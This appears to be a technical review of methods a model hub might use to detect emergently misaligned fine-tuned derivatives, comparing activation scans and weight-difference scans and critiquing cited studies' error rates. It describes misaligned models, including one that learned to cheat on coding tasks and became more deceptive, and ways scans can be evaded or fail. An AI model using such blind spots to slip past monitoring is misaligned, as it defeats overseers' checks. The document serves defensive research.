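For comparison, Nghiem and colleagues ran the same test with other measurements, including an "evil" persona vector. To build it, they had each base model write pairs of evil and helpful answers, then subtracted one group's average activations from the other's. This is the closest test of whether a single known direction is enough to identify dangerous checkpoints. The evil vector missed 3.7% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 25.5% of safe ones.

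| What the scan measured | How it made the prediction | Missed | Falsely flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven trait directions | Linear fit | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| "Evil" persona vector | Linear fit | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| "Evil" persona vector | Random forest | 14.7% | 8.4% |
| Main axis of drift in the seven traits | Random forest | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Distance moved, in any direction | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% |

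The headline comparison, 1.8% and 2.0% against 3.7% and 25.5%, changes two things at once, because it uses a random forest for the seven trait directions and a linear fit for the persona vector. (The researchers properly chose that linear fit using only calibration data.) When both use a linear fit, the persona vector does about as well as the seven directions, but when both use a random forest, the seven directions do much better. The advantage seems to come from combining several directions with a method that can pick up patterns among them. Even then, the choice of method matters, since a second tree-based method flagged 11.6% of safe checkpoints when given the same seven numbers.

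A less prominent result suggests that one direction might be enough. The researchers used calibration data to remove traits one at a time until only honesty remained. A random forest using only the honesty score missed 2.76% of dangerous checkpoints. They give no false positive rate for it, so it's hard to say whether honesty detects dangerous checkpoints better than the persona vector or just flags more checkpoints overall. Honesty also isn't a misalignment direction in the sense used in earlier sections, because it comes from telling an ordinary model to be honest or dishonest.

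The scan in the bottom row of the table ignored direction and measured only how far the derivative had moved, yet it caught 76% of dangerous checkpoints with few false alarms. Seven random directions caught 56%. In this test, dangerous models had usually moved further than safe ones, so any measurement that grows with distance will seem to detect misalignment. The trait directions clearly add something, since seven directions for style (such as formality and humour) missed 36.9%, but some of their success comes from distance.

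Directions taken from fine-tuned models worked less well here than directions taken from prompts. The researchers computed the seven directions along which the calibration models varied most, an approach they adapted from Soligo and colleagues. A linear fit on these missed 18.0%, and tree-based methods missed 49% to 59%. This is surprising given Nadaf's finding that prompted personas capture only part of what fine-tuning changes. The calibration data may explain it. For Qwen and Gemma, only the bad medical advice dataset produced any dangerous checkpoints, which leaves very little data for learning what misaligned fine-tunes have in common. A hub with a dozen varied model organisms per base model might get a different result.

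### Harmless models that move the same way

When Nghiem and colleagues looked at how the calibration models had moved within the seven traits, one axis accounted for 78.6% of the variation. Movement along it meant less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. In Llama and Gemma, harmless fine-tunes also moved along this axis, so the direction alone doesn't identify misalignment. Training these two models on school mathematics moved them in practically the same direction as training them on bad medical advice, and only the distance differed.

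Distance along the axis also isn't enough to tell how often a model will give misaligned answers. Two Llama fine-tunes had moved almost exactly the same distance, but the one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, and the one trained on subtle misinformation 29.2%. Only the full set of seven numbers distinguished the two models.

To check whether the scan was responding to harmful content or to fine-tuning in general, the researchers made matched pairs of models. They took prompts about extreme sports from a dataset with reckless answers and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each one. For every base model, they trained three derivatives on the reckless answers and three on the safe ones. The models trained on reckless answers had misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, compared with at most 0.5% for those trained on safe answers.

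The safe models' drift was still 72% as large as the reckless models' in Llama, 65% in Qwen, and about a third in Mistral and Gemma. Even so, the scan flagged 10 of the 12 finished models trained on reckless answers and none of the 12 trained on safe ones. The two it missed were Qwen derivatives with misalignment rates close to the 6% threshold. Across all checkpoints, it missed 6.2% and falsely flagged 0.9%.

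This is the most reassuring result in the study for a hub, because the two groups differed only in the content of the answers. But the test was small, with one subject and 1,000 training examples per model, and many people fine-tune for much longer. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. These models stayed well behaved throughout, but an alarm based on the main axis alone flagged about 69% of their checkpoints.

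They fixed this by adding a long harmless run to the calibration data and giving the alarm each model's training step count. The revised alarm caught every dangerous checkpoint in a long run on risky financial advice, and its false positive rate on Alpaca was zero for three models and 2.8% for Gemma. Someone monitoring their own training run always knows the step count, but a hub often won't have it, and an uploader could misreport it. Giving the alarm all seven traits as well as the step count didn't help. One version flagged 95% of Llama's Alpaca checkpoints, and another flagged about half of Gemma's.

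### Calibration that no longer fits

The scan can fail badly if its calibration data lack examples of the harmful behavior it is meant to detect. In a test that left bad medical advice out of the calibration set, the scan missed 85% of the dangerous medical checkpoints in Llama and all of them in Qwen and Gemma.

This result may come from how a random forest predicts, rather than from the medical models having moved somewhere unexpected. A random forest averages outcomes from its calibration data, so if every calibration model has a misalignment rate below 6%, no prediction can exceed 6%. This was true for Qwen and Gemma without the medical data. In a later experiment, the researchers left out all three harmful-advice datasets but kept the reckless sports data, and the scan missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints trained on advice. When they also removed the sports data, it missed 68%.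 For each base model, a hub apparently needs some organisms that are plainly misaligned, but not one for every harmful subject.

Another mismatch arises when a scan calibrated on LoRA models is applied to fully fine-tuned ones. The researchers tested this on 36 full fine-tuning runs. The scan missed 21.5% to 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints, depending on the tree-based method used, and flagged at most 2.6% of safe ones. The models moved in much the same direction as with LoRA (the cosine between matching runs was at least 0.91 for the two harmful-advice datasets). Drake and Eberstadt's fully fine-tuned model moved the other way, but it had stayed almost entirely aligned, whereas these models gave misaligned answers 17% to 37% of the time.

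The shift was therefore present, and the scan still scored the dangerous model higher in about 92% of random pairs of one dangerous and one safe model, but its predicted rates were too low. Lowering the cut-off from 6% to 3.5% would have reduced the miss rate from 21.7% to 8.9%, but the researchers could find that value only by checking which models were actually dangerous. Since a full-size upload may be either a full fine-tune or a merged adapter, a hub would want both kinds in its calibration set.

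Even when GPT-4.1 paraphrased the prompts that define the traits, the scan ranked models almost as well as before, but its miss rate at the same cut-off rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. In both cases, the ranking carried over better than the cut-off. The scan would therefore suit a hub that sends its highest-scoring uploads for behavioural evaluation better than one that blocks every upload above a fixed score.

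The scan never raised an alarm when the researchers started training from a model that was already misaligned. Recalibrating it helped, but only with many more false positives. Any scan of this type measures change from a starting model, so a hub has to know that the starting model isn't already misaligned.

### Separating insecure-code models from their bases

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, by Abdul Rafay Syed of Saarland University, reports an even higher figure for a much simpler scan. Syed fine-tuned four small models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on the insecure-code dataset. For each model, he ran 115 prompts through the base and the fine-tune, subtracted the average activations at the final layer to get a direction, and projected all 230 activations onto it. In all four models, the projection put 229 of the 230 activations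 (99.6%) on the correct side.

Syed took the direction from the same prompts used to test it, and also picked the final layer because it separated those prompts best. This is a serious problem in a space with so many dimensions. Suppose the activations were pure noise, with $n=115$ random vectors in each group and $d=1{,}536$ entries in each vector, as in the Qwen model Syed used. Subtracting the averages and testing on the same vectors would then give an expected accuracy of about

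$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}\right)=\Phi(2.58)\approx 99.5\%$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Real activations are far from independent noise, and the shifts Syed found are probably genuine. Noise would leave the two groups about 5 standard deviations apart, while the smallest gap Syed reports is 18.6. But the accuracy figure on its own is close to worthless as evidence.

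The test separates each fine-tune from its own base, but a hub needs to separate misaligned fine-tunes from harmless ones. The hub already knows that an upload differs from its base.

Syed included one harmless fine-tune, of Qwen on secure code with identical settings. Accuracy was 50.0%, which is chance, and the gap between the groups was 0.0. Syed concludes that the direction reflects the content of the training data and not the act of fine-tuning. However, a gap of 0.0 is suspicious. The direction points from one group's average activation to the other's, so any difference between the averages must produce a gap along it. A gap that rounds to zero means that training on secure code barely changed the average activation, while insecure code moved it by 95.5 on the same scale. By contrast, Nghiem and colleagues' harmless fine-tunes moved about a third to nearly three quarters as far as their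 harmful ones. An adapter that had failed to load or had learned almost nothing would produce Syed's numbers, and Syed reports no behavioural results for the secure-code model that would rule this out.

Syed measured misalignment by using a pattern-matching rule to count responses that contained code or code-like text, rather than having a judge grade the answers. The fine-tuned Qwen model gave such responses to 76 of 115 prompts, compared with 4 for its base model. Code in reply to a question about power is odd, but it may only mean that the model has overfitted to a dataset full of code. The usual scoring method sets such answers aside as neither aligned nor misaligned. Fifteen of the 115 prompts were also labelled as coding prompts, where code is expected.

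The paper's better evidence comes from subtracting the direction from the activations. This reduced the number of responses with stray code from 70 to 32 in Qwen and from 83 to 32 in Llama, with smaller or similar drops in the other two models. Random directions of equal size had almost no effect in three of the four models. The subtraction also worked on 12 prompts Syed had held out of the earlier steps. So the direction is related to the models' habit of writing code everywhere. Syed recommends adding this kind of probe to the evaluation of fine-tuned models now, which seems premature because nobody has shown that it can distinguish a misaligned derivative from a well-behaved one.

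### Sparse-autoencoder features as detectors

Averaging can blend several changes into one vector. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate them. It is trained to express each activation as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a very long list. Many latents correspond to something recognisable, such as sarcasm or legal language.

Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran their 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose. From the top 1,000, they kept the ten that most changed the model's behaviour when added to or subtracted from its activations. The strongest was latent number 10, which they named "toxic persona" because it activates most on toxic speech by disreputable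 characters.

The rise in this one latent separated every misaligned fine-tune the researchers examined from every aligned one, across subjects from car repair to law. The most relevant latents could do this with a single prompt, so a scan would take very little compute. This test is also partly circular, because the researchers ranked the latents using nine of the misaligned models. But the latent also worked for models trained on subtly incorrect advice, which were not used in the ranking.

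The aligned models in the comparison were trained on correct answers about the same subjects, so they were reasonable controls for ordinary assistants, but they weren't much like the role-play and uncensored models common on model hubs. The toxic persona latent also responds strongly to jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a character, and other latents in the top ten relate to fan fiction and sarcasm. A model fine-tuned to write convincing villains could activate several of these latents more strongly.

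However, the latent picked up problems that the standard questions missed. One model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks had become more deceptive. It scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but its toxic persona latent was still more active than normal. This is only one model, but it gives some support to the worry that a scan built around the usual questions would overlook derivatives that are mainly deceptive.

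The latent also rose when just 5% of the training data was bad, although misalignment didn't appear until the share reached 25% for health advice or 75% for code. Wang and colleagues see this rise as an early warning. It does give a warning to a developer who can stop and clean the dataset, but a hub would have to decide whether to flag a finished model that behaves well in every test.

They also point out that this was an easy case because they already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, a grader could recognise it, and the fine-tuning was brief enough that an autoencoder trained on the original model still fitted the new one. A heavily retrained derivative might need an autoencoder trained on both models together.

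GPT-4o's weights are not public, so a hub would need an autoencoder for each open base model. Nghiem and colleagues trained small ones for their four models and used all the latents together to predict misalignment. Each autoencoder had 256 latents and took a few seconds to train. These scans missed 31.8% to 41.9% of dangerous checkpoints. The result is weak evidence of how well a large autoencoder would work, but it suggests that the method works poorly if a hub shrinks the autoencoder to save compute.

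### Reading a shift without a reference direction

All the methods so far look for something researchers have seen before. Another approach is to try to interpret the shift itself. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues did this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They took 10,000 samples of random web text unrelated to the fine-tuning, ran them through a base model and its derivative, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens.

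They interpreted each difference in two ways. First, they inserted it into a prompt that normally makes the model repeat a word, and checked which words came out. Second, they added a multiple of it to the derivative's activations while the derivative wrote an answer. With a Qwen model that had learned risky financial advice, the first method produced words such as "stocks" and "investments". Under the second, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a pitch for high-growth shares.

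To test how informative the results were, they gave them to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 organisms had learned. GPT-5 identified the general subject for 91% of the organisms when it had these results and could ask the models five questions, compared with 39% when it could ask 50 questions but had no access to the activations. Twenty of the organisms had learned false facts, six had learned to play a word game, and only six were emergently misaligned. The activation results alone revealed bad training data or strange behaviour in three of those last six.

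A hub could use this to catch what a fixed direction misses, such as a derivative that became misaligned in a new way. It wouldn't need the exact starting checkpoint. In a test on ten false-fact models, GPT-5 did about as well when each was compared with the original pretrained model, before any chat training. But the trace most clearly shows the subject of the training data. A good medical assistant and a dangerous one may both produce medical words, so someone would still have to find out which one the model was.

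Minder and colleagues think the traces are so clear because the fine-tuned models overfit. If every training example is about cake, a model can reduce its errors by representing cake all the time, even when the text is about something else. When they replaced this constant part of the fine-tuned models' activations with the base model's, the fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their training data, and two of the three tested also got better at predicting ordinary text.

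The researchers found little or no trace after general chat fine-tuning, and a weaker trace after more realistic training on a particular field than after narrow training. When they added one ordinary web document for every ten false-fact documents, the traces weakened considerably, and at equal amounts GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the subject of the training. Some of the models trained on mixed data, especially a small Llama model, had also learned the false facts less well, which explains part of the weakening in those models.

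Real uploaders often mix their data, so laboratory organisms may be easier to detect than the models a hub would receive. But misalignment may not respond to dilution as false facts do. Dilution had nearly the opposite effect in Wang and colleagues' mixtures, where the toxic persona latent was still raised with 5% bad data, even though the misaligned answers had already disappeared at much higher shares of bad data. Wang and colleagues diluted with correct answers on the same subject and tracked one latent chosen for its link to misalignment, while Minder and colleagues added unrelated text and looked for any sign of the topic. A persona latent may well survive dilution better than signs of the topic do, and a scan for misalignment only has to detect the latent.

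## Comparing a derivative's weights with its base

A weight scan only reads stored numbers, so a hub could apply it to files it never runs. The scan computes the weight difference $\Delta W$ separately for each matrix in the model.

### Forming the weight difference

For a full-size upload, the hub subtracts the base model's matrix from the derivative's:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{derivative}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

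A LoRA adapter needs no subtraction, because the file already contains the change:

$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

Here $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ is a constant that the adapter's maker chose. The adapters in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* have $r=16$ and $\alpha=64$, so they change the weights by four times the product $BA$. A scan that left out the factor $\alpha/r$ would get the size of many updates wrong.

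Since $A$ and $B$ are much smaller than $\Delta W$, it's tempting to compare two adapters by comparing their $A$ matrices and their $B$ matrices. But many different pairs produce the same update. For any invertible $r\times r$ matrix $R$,

$$BA=(BR)(R^{-1}A)$$

Take an adapter of rank 1 with a scale of 1, where $B$ is the column $(3,4)$ and $A$ is the row $(1,0)$:

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}3\\4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&0\end{pmatrix}$$

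Doubling $B$ and halving $A$ gives $(6,8)$ and $(0.5,0)$. Their product is unchanged, so the model behaves exactly as before, although $B$ is twice as long.

The singular value decomposition removes this ambiguity because it depends only on $\Delta W$. It writes the update as a sum of simple pieces:

$$\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each right singular vector $v_i$ is a direction in the matrix's input that the update responds to. The matching left singular vector $u_i$ is the direction that the update adds to the output, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the response. In the example, both versions of the adapter have a top singular value of 5, with left vector $(0.6,0.8)$ and right vector $(1,0)$.

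A second reason not to compare $A$ matrices is that they can be similar just because training started from the same random numbers. Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, trained adapters for Llama 2 7B on classification and on summarization. Runs that started from the same random numbers had very similar $A$ matrices even when the tasks differed, while runs that started from different numbers had $A$ matrices with little in common even when the task was the same. Training barely changed $A$ in either case. A laboratory that trains all its model organisms from one random seed could therefore find a strong resemblance among them that someone else's misaligned upload would lack.

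### Size and singular values

The simplest test measures how large the update is, using the Frobenius norm:

$$\|\Delta W\|_F=\sqrt{\sum_{j,k}\Delta W_{jk}^2}=\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$$

The norm is 5 in the example. Nghiem and colleagues used the norm as a baseline on the 468 checkpoints from their activation scan. A single norm for the whole adapter missed 50.2% of dangerous checkpoints and falsely flagged 16.7% of safe ones. Using a separate norm for each layer reduced these rates to 17.1% and 10.8%.

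The per-layer result is surprisingly good. It came from a linear fit and roughly matched the linear fit on the seven trait directions, though the random forest on those directions did much better. The 17.1% figure somewhat overstates performance, because the researchers report each baseline with whichever prediction method missed the fewest dangerous checkpoints in the test itself. The figure's confidence interval is also wide, from 6.8% to 30.7%.

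A bigger problem for a hub is that these adapters were all trained with nearly the same settings. Every run used the same rank, changed the same two kinds of attention matrix, and made two passes over 1,000 examples. Only the learning rate varied, and the researchers chose it for each combination of model and dataset to keep the answers coherent. Since a higher learning rate generally produces a larger update, the norm may partly have reflected which dataset a model was trained on. People who upload to a hub vary all of these settings. Someone who trains a harmless customer-service model for a week will probably produce a larger update than someone who trains briefly on bad medical advice.

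The individual singular values of an update can help show whether it came from a merged adapter or full fine-tuning. If someone merges a rank-16 adapter into a full-size model, the update to each matrix has at most 16 sizeable singular values, plus many tiny ones from rounding. Full fine-tuning usually leaves far more sizeable ones. A hub could use this difference to help choose a threshold, since the trait-space scan missed many more dangerous models when it applied a LoRA threshold to full fine-tunes.

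However, singular values don't show what a model has learned. Replacing the column $(3,4)$ with $(5,0)$ changes the output direction but leaves the singular value at 5. Broad misalignment also doesn't require an unusual set of singular values, since Soligo and colleagues produced it with a rank-one adapter, which has only one non-zero singular value. Some backdoor detectors do check for anomalies in singular values, but they are designed to find hidden triggers.

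### Overlap with known organisms

A more informative test compares the singular vectors of an upload with those of known organisms. Let the columns of $Q_s$ be the upload's top $k$ singular vectors at some matrix, and the columns of $Q_t$ the organism's. The overlap has the same form as Nadaf's measure of agreement between persona subspaces:

$$\frac{1}{k}\,\|Q_s^{\top}Q_t\|_F^2=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i$$

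where the $\theta_i$ are the principal angles between the two subspaces. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) uses this score to compare LoRA updates with full fine-tunes. If an organism's update writes along $(0,1)$, its overlap with the example adapter is $0.8^2=0.64$. As *Making LoRA Identifiable* (2026) points out, principal angles stay the same when the vectors rotate within their subspace, so the score doesn't depend on how anyone happened to describe the subspace.

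For adapters, the hub should probably compare left singular vectors. The right ones lie in the row space of $A$, which mostly reflects the random seed. The left ones lie in the column space of $B$, and Ban and Ji found that $B$ matrices stayed fairly similar across seeds. But they also stayed fairly similar between classification and summarization, so two harmless adapters can overlap well above chance.

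Some evidence suggests that organisms share a subspace of the weights. According to Nadaf, *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* (Arturi et al., 2025) reports that different narrow tasks change overlapping low-rank subspaces. Nadaf built the eight-dimensional weight subspace mentioned earlier from the $B$ matrices of the medical, financial and sports organisms, at the matrices that write to the residual stream in the middle half of the layers. When Nadaf trained a new misaligned model, 17.1% of the squared size of its $B$ matrices lay within this subspace, compared with 0.16% expected by chance.

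This is weaker evidence for a scan than it appears, because the new model was trained on risky financial advice, as was one of the three model organisms that defined the subspace. A more useful test would measure how much a model trained on some other harmful subject overlaps with the subspace.

The measure also uses $B$ alone, so it can change when the model doesn't. Suppose $B$ has two columns of equal length, one inside the reference subspace and one at right angles to it. Half of $B$'s squared norm is then inside the subspace. If someone triples the first column and divides the first row of $A$ by three, the share rises to 90%, but $\Delta W$ stays the same. This is unlikely to have distorted Nadaf's comparison, because all the adapters came from ordinary training, but a hub should compute the share from $\Delta W$.

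Organisms need to be compared with harmless adapters, which also appear to share structure. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) took 500 adapters for Mistral 7B, each trained on a different ordinary language task, and extracted a low-dimensional shared subspace for every layer. An organism could therefore overlap with other organisms largely because it overlaps with adapters in general. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* makes a related point about attention heads and other components, citing earlier work that found substantial overlap between the circuits for unrelated tasks. A hub would need two reference subspaces for each base model, one from organisms and one from harmless adapters, and should look for uploads that overlap unusually strongly with the organism subspace after accounting for their overlap with the harmless one.

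Even a well-calibrated overlap test could miss misaligned models. In another experiment, Nadaf blocked training updates along the shared weight subspace. The share of the update inside that subspace fell from 17.1% to 0.08%, less than expected by chance. The model still gave misaligned answers 20.9% of the time, compared with 22.6% without the restriction. This was a single run, and an ordinary uploader wouldn't train this way, but it shows that a model can become broadly misaligned even when its update barely overlaps the shared subspace.

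The score also ignores sign, because the updates $\Delta W$ and $-\Delta W$ have the same singular subspaces. A derivative that someone had deliberately moved away from an organism could therefore get a perfect score.

### Cosine with a reference update

Cosine similarity keeps the sign. If $M$ is a reference update from a misaligned model, the scan treats both matrices as long lists of numbers and computes

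$$\cos(\Delta W,M)=\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Delta W^{\top}M)}{\|\Delta W\|_F\,\|M\|_F}$$

The top line is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. Fierro and Roger proposed a test of this kind in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2026).

This test has a serious difficulty with LoRA. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pin Once, Swap Light*, wanted adapters for related tasks to share a common part, so that a server could store it once. They had to add the cosine to the training objective, because adapters that people train separately settle into unaligned solutions even within one field, such as mathematics. Writing the top line of the cosine in terms of two adapters' factors suggests why:

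$$\mathrm{Tr}\big((B_1A_1)^{\top}B_2A_2\big)=\mathrm{Tr}\big(B_1^{\top}B_2\,A_2A_1^{\top}\big)$$

If the two $A$ matrices were initialized with different random values and changed little during training, $A_2A_1^{\top}$ is close to zero, so the cosine is also close to zero, however similar $B_1$ and $B_2$ are.

Suppose two rank-$r$ adapters take one step of plain gradient descent on identical data, starting from different random $A$ matrices with $k$ columns. The expected cosine between their updates is then roughly $r/k$, or 0.004 for rank 16 and 4,096 columns. If the reference comes from full fine-tuning on that data, the expected cosine rises to about $\sqrt{r/k}$, or 0.06. Real training takes many steps and $A$ moves a little, so the true values will differ. Still, a hub using this test would do better with a reference from a full fine-tune, or from an average over organisms with many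 different seeds, than with one from a single adapter.

Small cosines can still be useful, because a whole model has billions of entries and chance values are even smaller. The harder problem is that harmless training can produce values just as high. Nadaf calculated the direction in weight space that most increases a model's preference for misaligned answers over aligned ones, then compared it with the first training step on several datasets. The average cosine was 0.0192 for insecure code and 0.0233 for harmless chat. It was highest, at 0.0316, for insecure-code data in which the answers no longer matched their prompts. A random direction scored about 0.000003.

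By the same measure, the three finished organisms scored five to seven times lower than the first training step on insecure code, and lower than the first step on harmless chat. A threshold low enough to flag these organisms would therefore also have flagged the first step on an ordinary chat dataset. Comparing a finished model with a single step isn't quite fair, and Nadaf didn't design the measurement as a scan.

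Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Northeastern University in Shenyang, studied drift towards a harmful reference more directly in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. They fine-tuned a model on harmful examples and called the resulting change in its weights a danger direction. They made a safety direction similarly, by training the model to prefer safe answers. To check the directions, they moved the original model's weights along each one. As expected, the model's safety fell along the danger direction and rose along the safety direction.

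They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 ordinary instructions and projected the accumulated weight change onto both directions. The projection onto the danger direction rose steadily, while the one onto the safety direction stayed near zero. The model also became less safe, with its score from an automated grader falling from about 5 to below 1, so flagging the drift wouldn't have been a false alarm in the usual sense. But the study concerns general loss of safety, not emergent misalignment, and scanning a hub for this kind of danger direction might mostly find uncensored models.

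The size of the projection was also a poor guide to the damage. While it rose from 0 to about 6, the safety score fell only from 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, and most of the safety loss came afterward. A hub would have had little room to set a fixed threshold between a model that had lost some of its safety and one that had lost nearly all of it.

### Why weight and activation directions differ

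The activation studies might seem to offer a short cut, in which a hub takes a misalignment direction from the residual stream and looks for it in $\Delta W$. Nadaf's training experiments and failed weight edits, described earlier, suggest that this doesn't work, partly because later layers transform whatever a matrix adds. The singular value decomposition shows another reason. For an input $x$, the update changes the matrix's output by

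$$\Delta W x=\sum_i\sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot x)\,u_i$$

The example adapter adds $(6,8)$ to the output when the input is $(2,7)$, and nothing when the input is $(0,7)$. Two uploads with equally large updates can therefore have very different effects, depending on how often real inputs point along the updates' right singular vectors. That frequency can't be determined from the weights alone.

Many matrices don't write to the residual stream. Nghiem and colleagues' adapters changed only the query and value matrices, which attention uses to decide which earlier tokens to read and what to take from them. The outputs of these matrices lie in different spaces from the residual stream, so a cosine between their left singular vectors and a misalignment direction is meaningless.

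There is a correct way to translate an activation direction into weights. For a prompt $x$, let $h(\theta;x)$ be the activation at the chosen layer in a model with weights $\theta$. Its projection onto the misalignment direction $\hat r$ is a single number, and the gradient of this number gives the change in weights that would increase it fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta\big(\hat r\cdot h(\theta;x)\big)=J^{\top}\hat r,\qquad J=\frac{\partial h}{\partial\theta}$$

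Nadaf describes this calculation and says it would take one backward pass per prompt, but didn't carry it out. A hub could do it once for the base model and then compare every derivative with the result. But the gradient describes only small changes from the base model, so it might be a bad approximation for a heavily trained derivative. Nadaf also didn't measure the overlap between the activation subspace and the weight subspace from the organisms, so it remains a conjecture that both reflect the same structure.

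Two models can also reach similar activations by changing different matrices. Nadaf's weight subspace comes from attention-output and MLP matrices. An adapter that changes only queries and values includes neither, so it would have no score on that test, whatever its behaviour. An activation scan avoids this problem because it measures the combined effect of all the changes.

### A test for hubs that cannot run every upload

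Norms are the only weight tests with published error rates for detecting emergent misalignment, and a per-layer norm is also the easiest to compute. It requires a set of derivatives whose behaviour the hub has already measured, but no reference direction. The hub would have to calibrate it separately for different ranks, different sets of trained matrices and full fine-tunes, because the scores are only comparable between models made in similar ways.

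The overlap of left singular vectors would be the best addition for adapters. It depends less on the random seed than a cosine between whole updates, and longer training alone doesn't increase it. To recover the sign, the hub could run its prompts through the base model once and store the average input $\mu$ to each matrix. Because the update is linear, $\Delta W\mu$ is exactly the average change it would make to that matrix's output on those inputs. If $\mu$ is $(2,7)$, the example adapter gives $(6,8)$ and its reverse gives $(-6,-8)$. The hub could then take the cosine between an upload's $\Delta W\mu$ and an organism's at the same matrix, without running the upload. This comparison still doesn't account for how the changed layers affect one another, and none of these studies tested it.

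A hub could reasonably use a weight score to choose which uploads to put through an activation scan first. It shouldn't clear an upload because its score is low, because even the per-layer norms missed about one in six dangerous checkpoints when the training was nearly identical.

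## Carrying a direction to other model families and sizes

Both kinds of scan depend on model organisms built from the same base model as the upload, and a hub holds derivatives of many base models. If a misalignment direction from a Qwen model could also screen derivatives of Llama or Gemma, it would save a lot of work.

The direction can't be copied directly to a model of another family or size. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1,536 entries in its residual stream and Gemma 2 2B has 2,304, so a dot product between their vectors is undefined. The Qwen model has 28 layers and Llama 3.2 1B has 16, so it's also unclear which layers correspond. Even when unrelated models have the same width, such as Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B with 3,584 entries each, a dot product between their vectors is meaningless because each pretraining run produces its own coordinates.

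The coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary. Suppose we use a rotation matrix $Q$ to replace every residual stream vector $x$ with $Qx$, each matrix $W$ that writes to the stream with $QW$, and each one that reads from it with $WQ^{\top}$. The rotations cancel, so the model gives the same answers (the normalisation steps need a small adjustment), but the misalignment direction moves from $\hat r$ to $Q\hat r$. For example, a quarter turn takes $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(-0.8, 0.6)$, and the cosine between the two is zero. A scan that kept the old direction would fail on the rotated model, even though the model's behaviour hadn't changed. Models from different companies differ by much more than a rotation.

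### Fitting a map between two models

One remedy is to run the same prompts through both models and learn to predict one model's activations from the other's. Syed did this in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*. Let row $i$ of $X_s$ be the source model's activation on prompt $i$, and row $i$ of $X_t$ the target's. Ridge regression looks for the matrix $M$ that minimises

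$$\|X_sM-X_t\|_F^2+\lambda\|M\|_F^2$$

The second term, with $\lambda=1$ here, discourages large entries. The solution is

$$M=(X_s^{\top}X_s+\lambda I)^{-1}X_s^{\top}X_t$$

and the source direction, written as a row, becomes $v_t=v_sM$ in the target. For instance, suppose the source has two entries and the target three:

$$(0.6,\;0.8)\begin{pmatrix}1&0&2\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}=(0.6,\;0.8,\;1.2)$$

Activations are harder to pair when the models use different tokenizers. One model may treat a long word as a single token where another splits it into three, so the tenth token can be at a different point in the text for each model. Syed avoids this problem by using only the last token of each prompt, when both models have processed the whole text, though even this token usually belongs to the chat format, which differs between families. This method yields only one pair of activations per prompt.

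Syed fitted the roughly 3.5 million entries of the map from Qwen to Gemma on only 115 prompts, so the map can't carry over most of a direction. It discards any part of the source direction outside the span of the source activations used to fit it, and its output is always a weighted sum of the target model's activations on the same prompts.

### Twelve transfers between four small models

Syed tested every ordered pair of his four models, each fine-tuned on insecure code. He checked how well the mapped direction separated the fine-tuned target from its base model, where chance is 50%. He then subtracted the direction from the fine-tuned target's activations and counted how many of 115 responses still contained stray code.

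| Source → target | Accuracy | 95% interval | Responses with stray code, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen → Gemma | 23% | 4–97% | 49 → 49 |
| Llama → Gemma | 93% | 8–97% | 49 → 49 |
| Ministral → Gemma | 90% | 20–97% | 50 → 50 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 77% | 64–85% | 70 → 27 |
| Llama → Qwen | 75% | 68–81% | 70 → 70 |
| Ministral → Qwen | 85% | 67–87% | 72 → 71 |
| Qwen → Llama | 77% | 67–83% | 79 → 33 |
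| Gemma → Llama | 87% | 75–93% | 79 → 56 |
| Ministral → Llama | 92% | 74–93% | 82 → 69 |
| Qwen → Ministral | 72% | 65–80% | 55 → 30 |
| Gemma → Ministral | 90% | 84–93% | 55 → 35 |
| Llama → Ministral | 80% | 69–84% | 55 → 55 |

Gemma to Ministral is the most convincing transfer, with high accuracy and a narrow interval. Qwen to Gemma is the worst, and its 23% accuracy contradicts Syed's statement that all twelve pairs were above chance. The direction separated the two groups to some extent but pointed the wrong way. A scan using it would have rated the misaligned Gemma as safer than its base, and a hub with no Gemma organism couldn't have known to reverse the sign.

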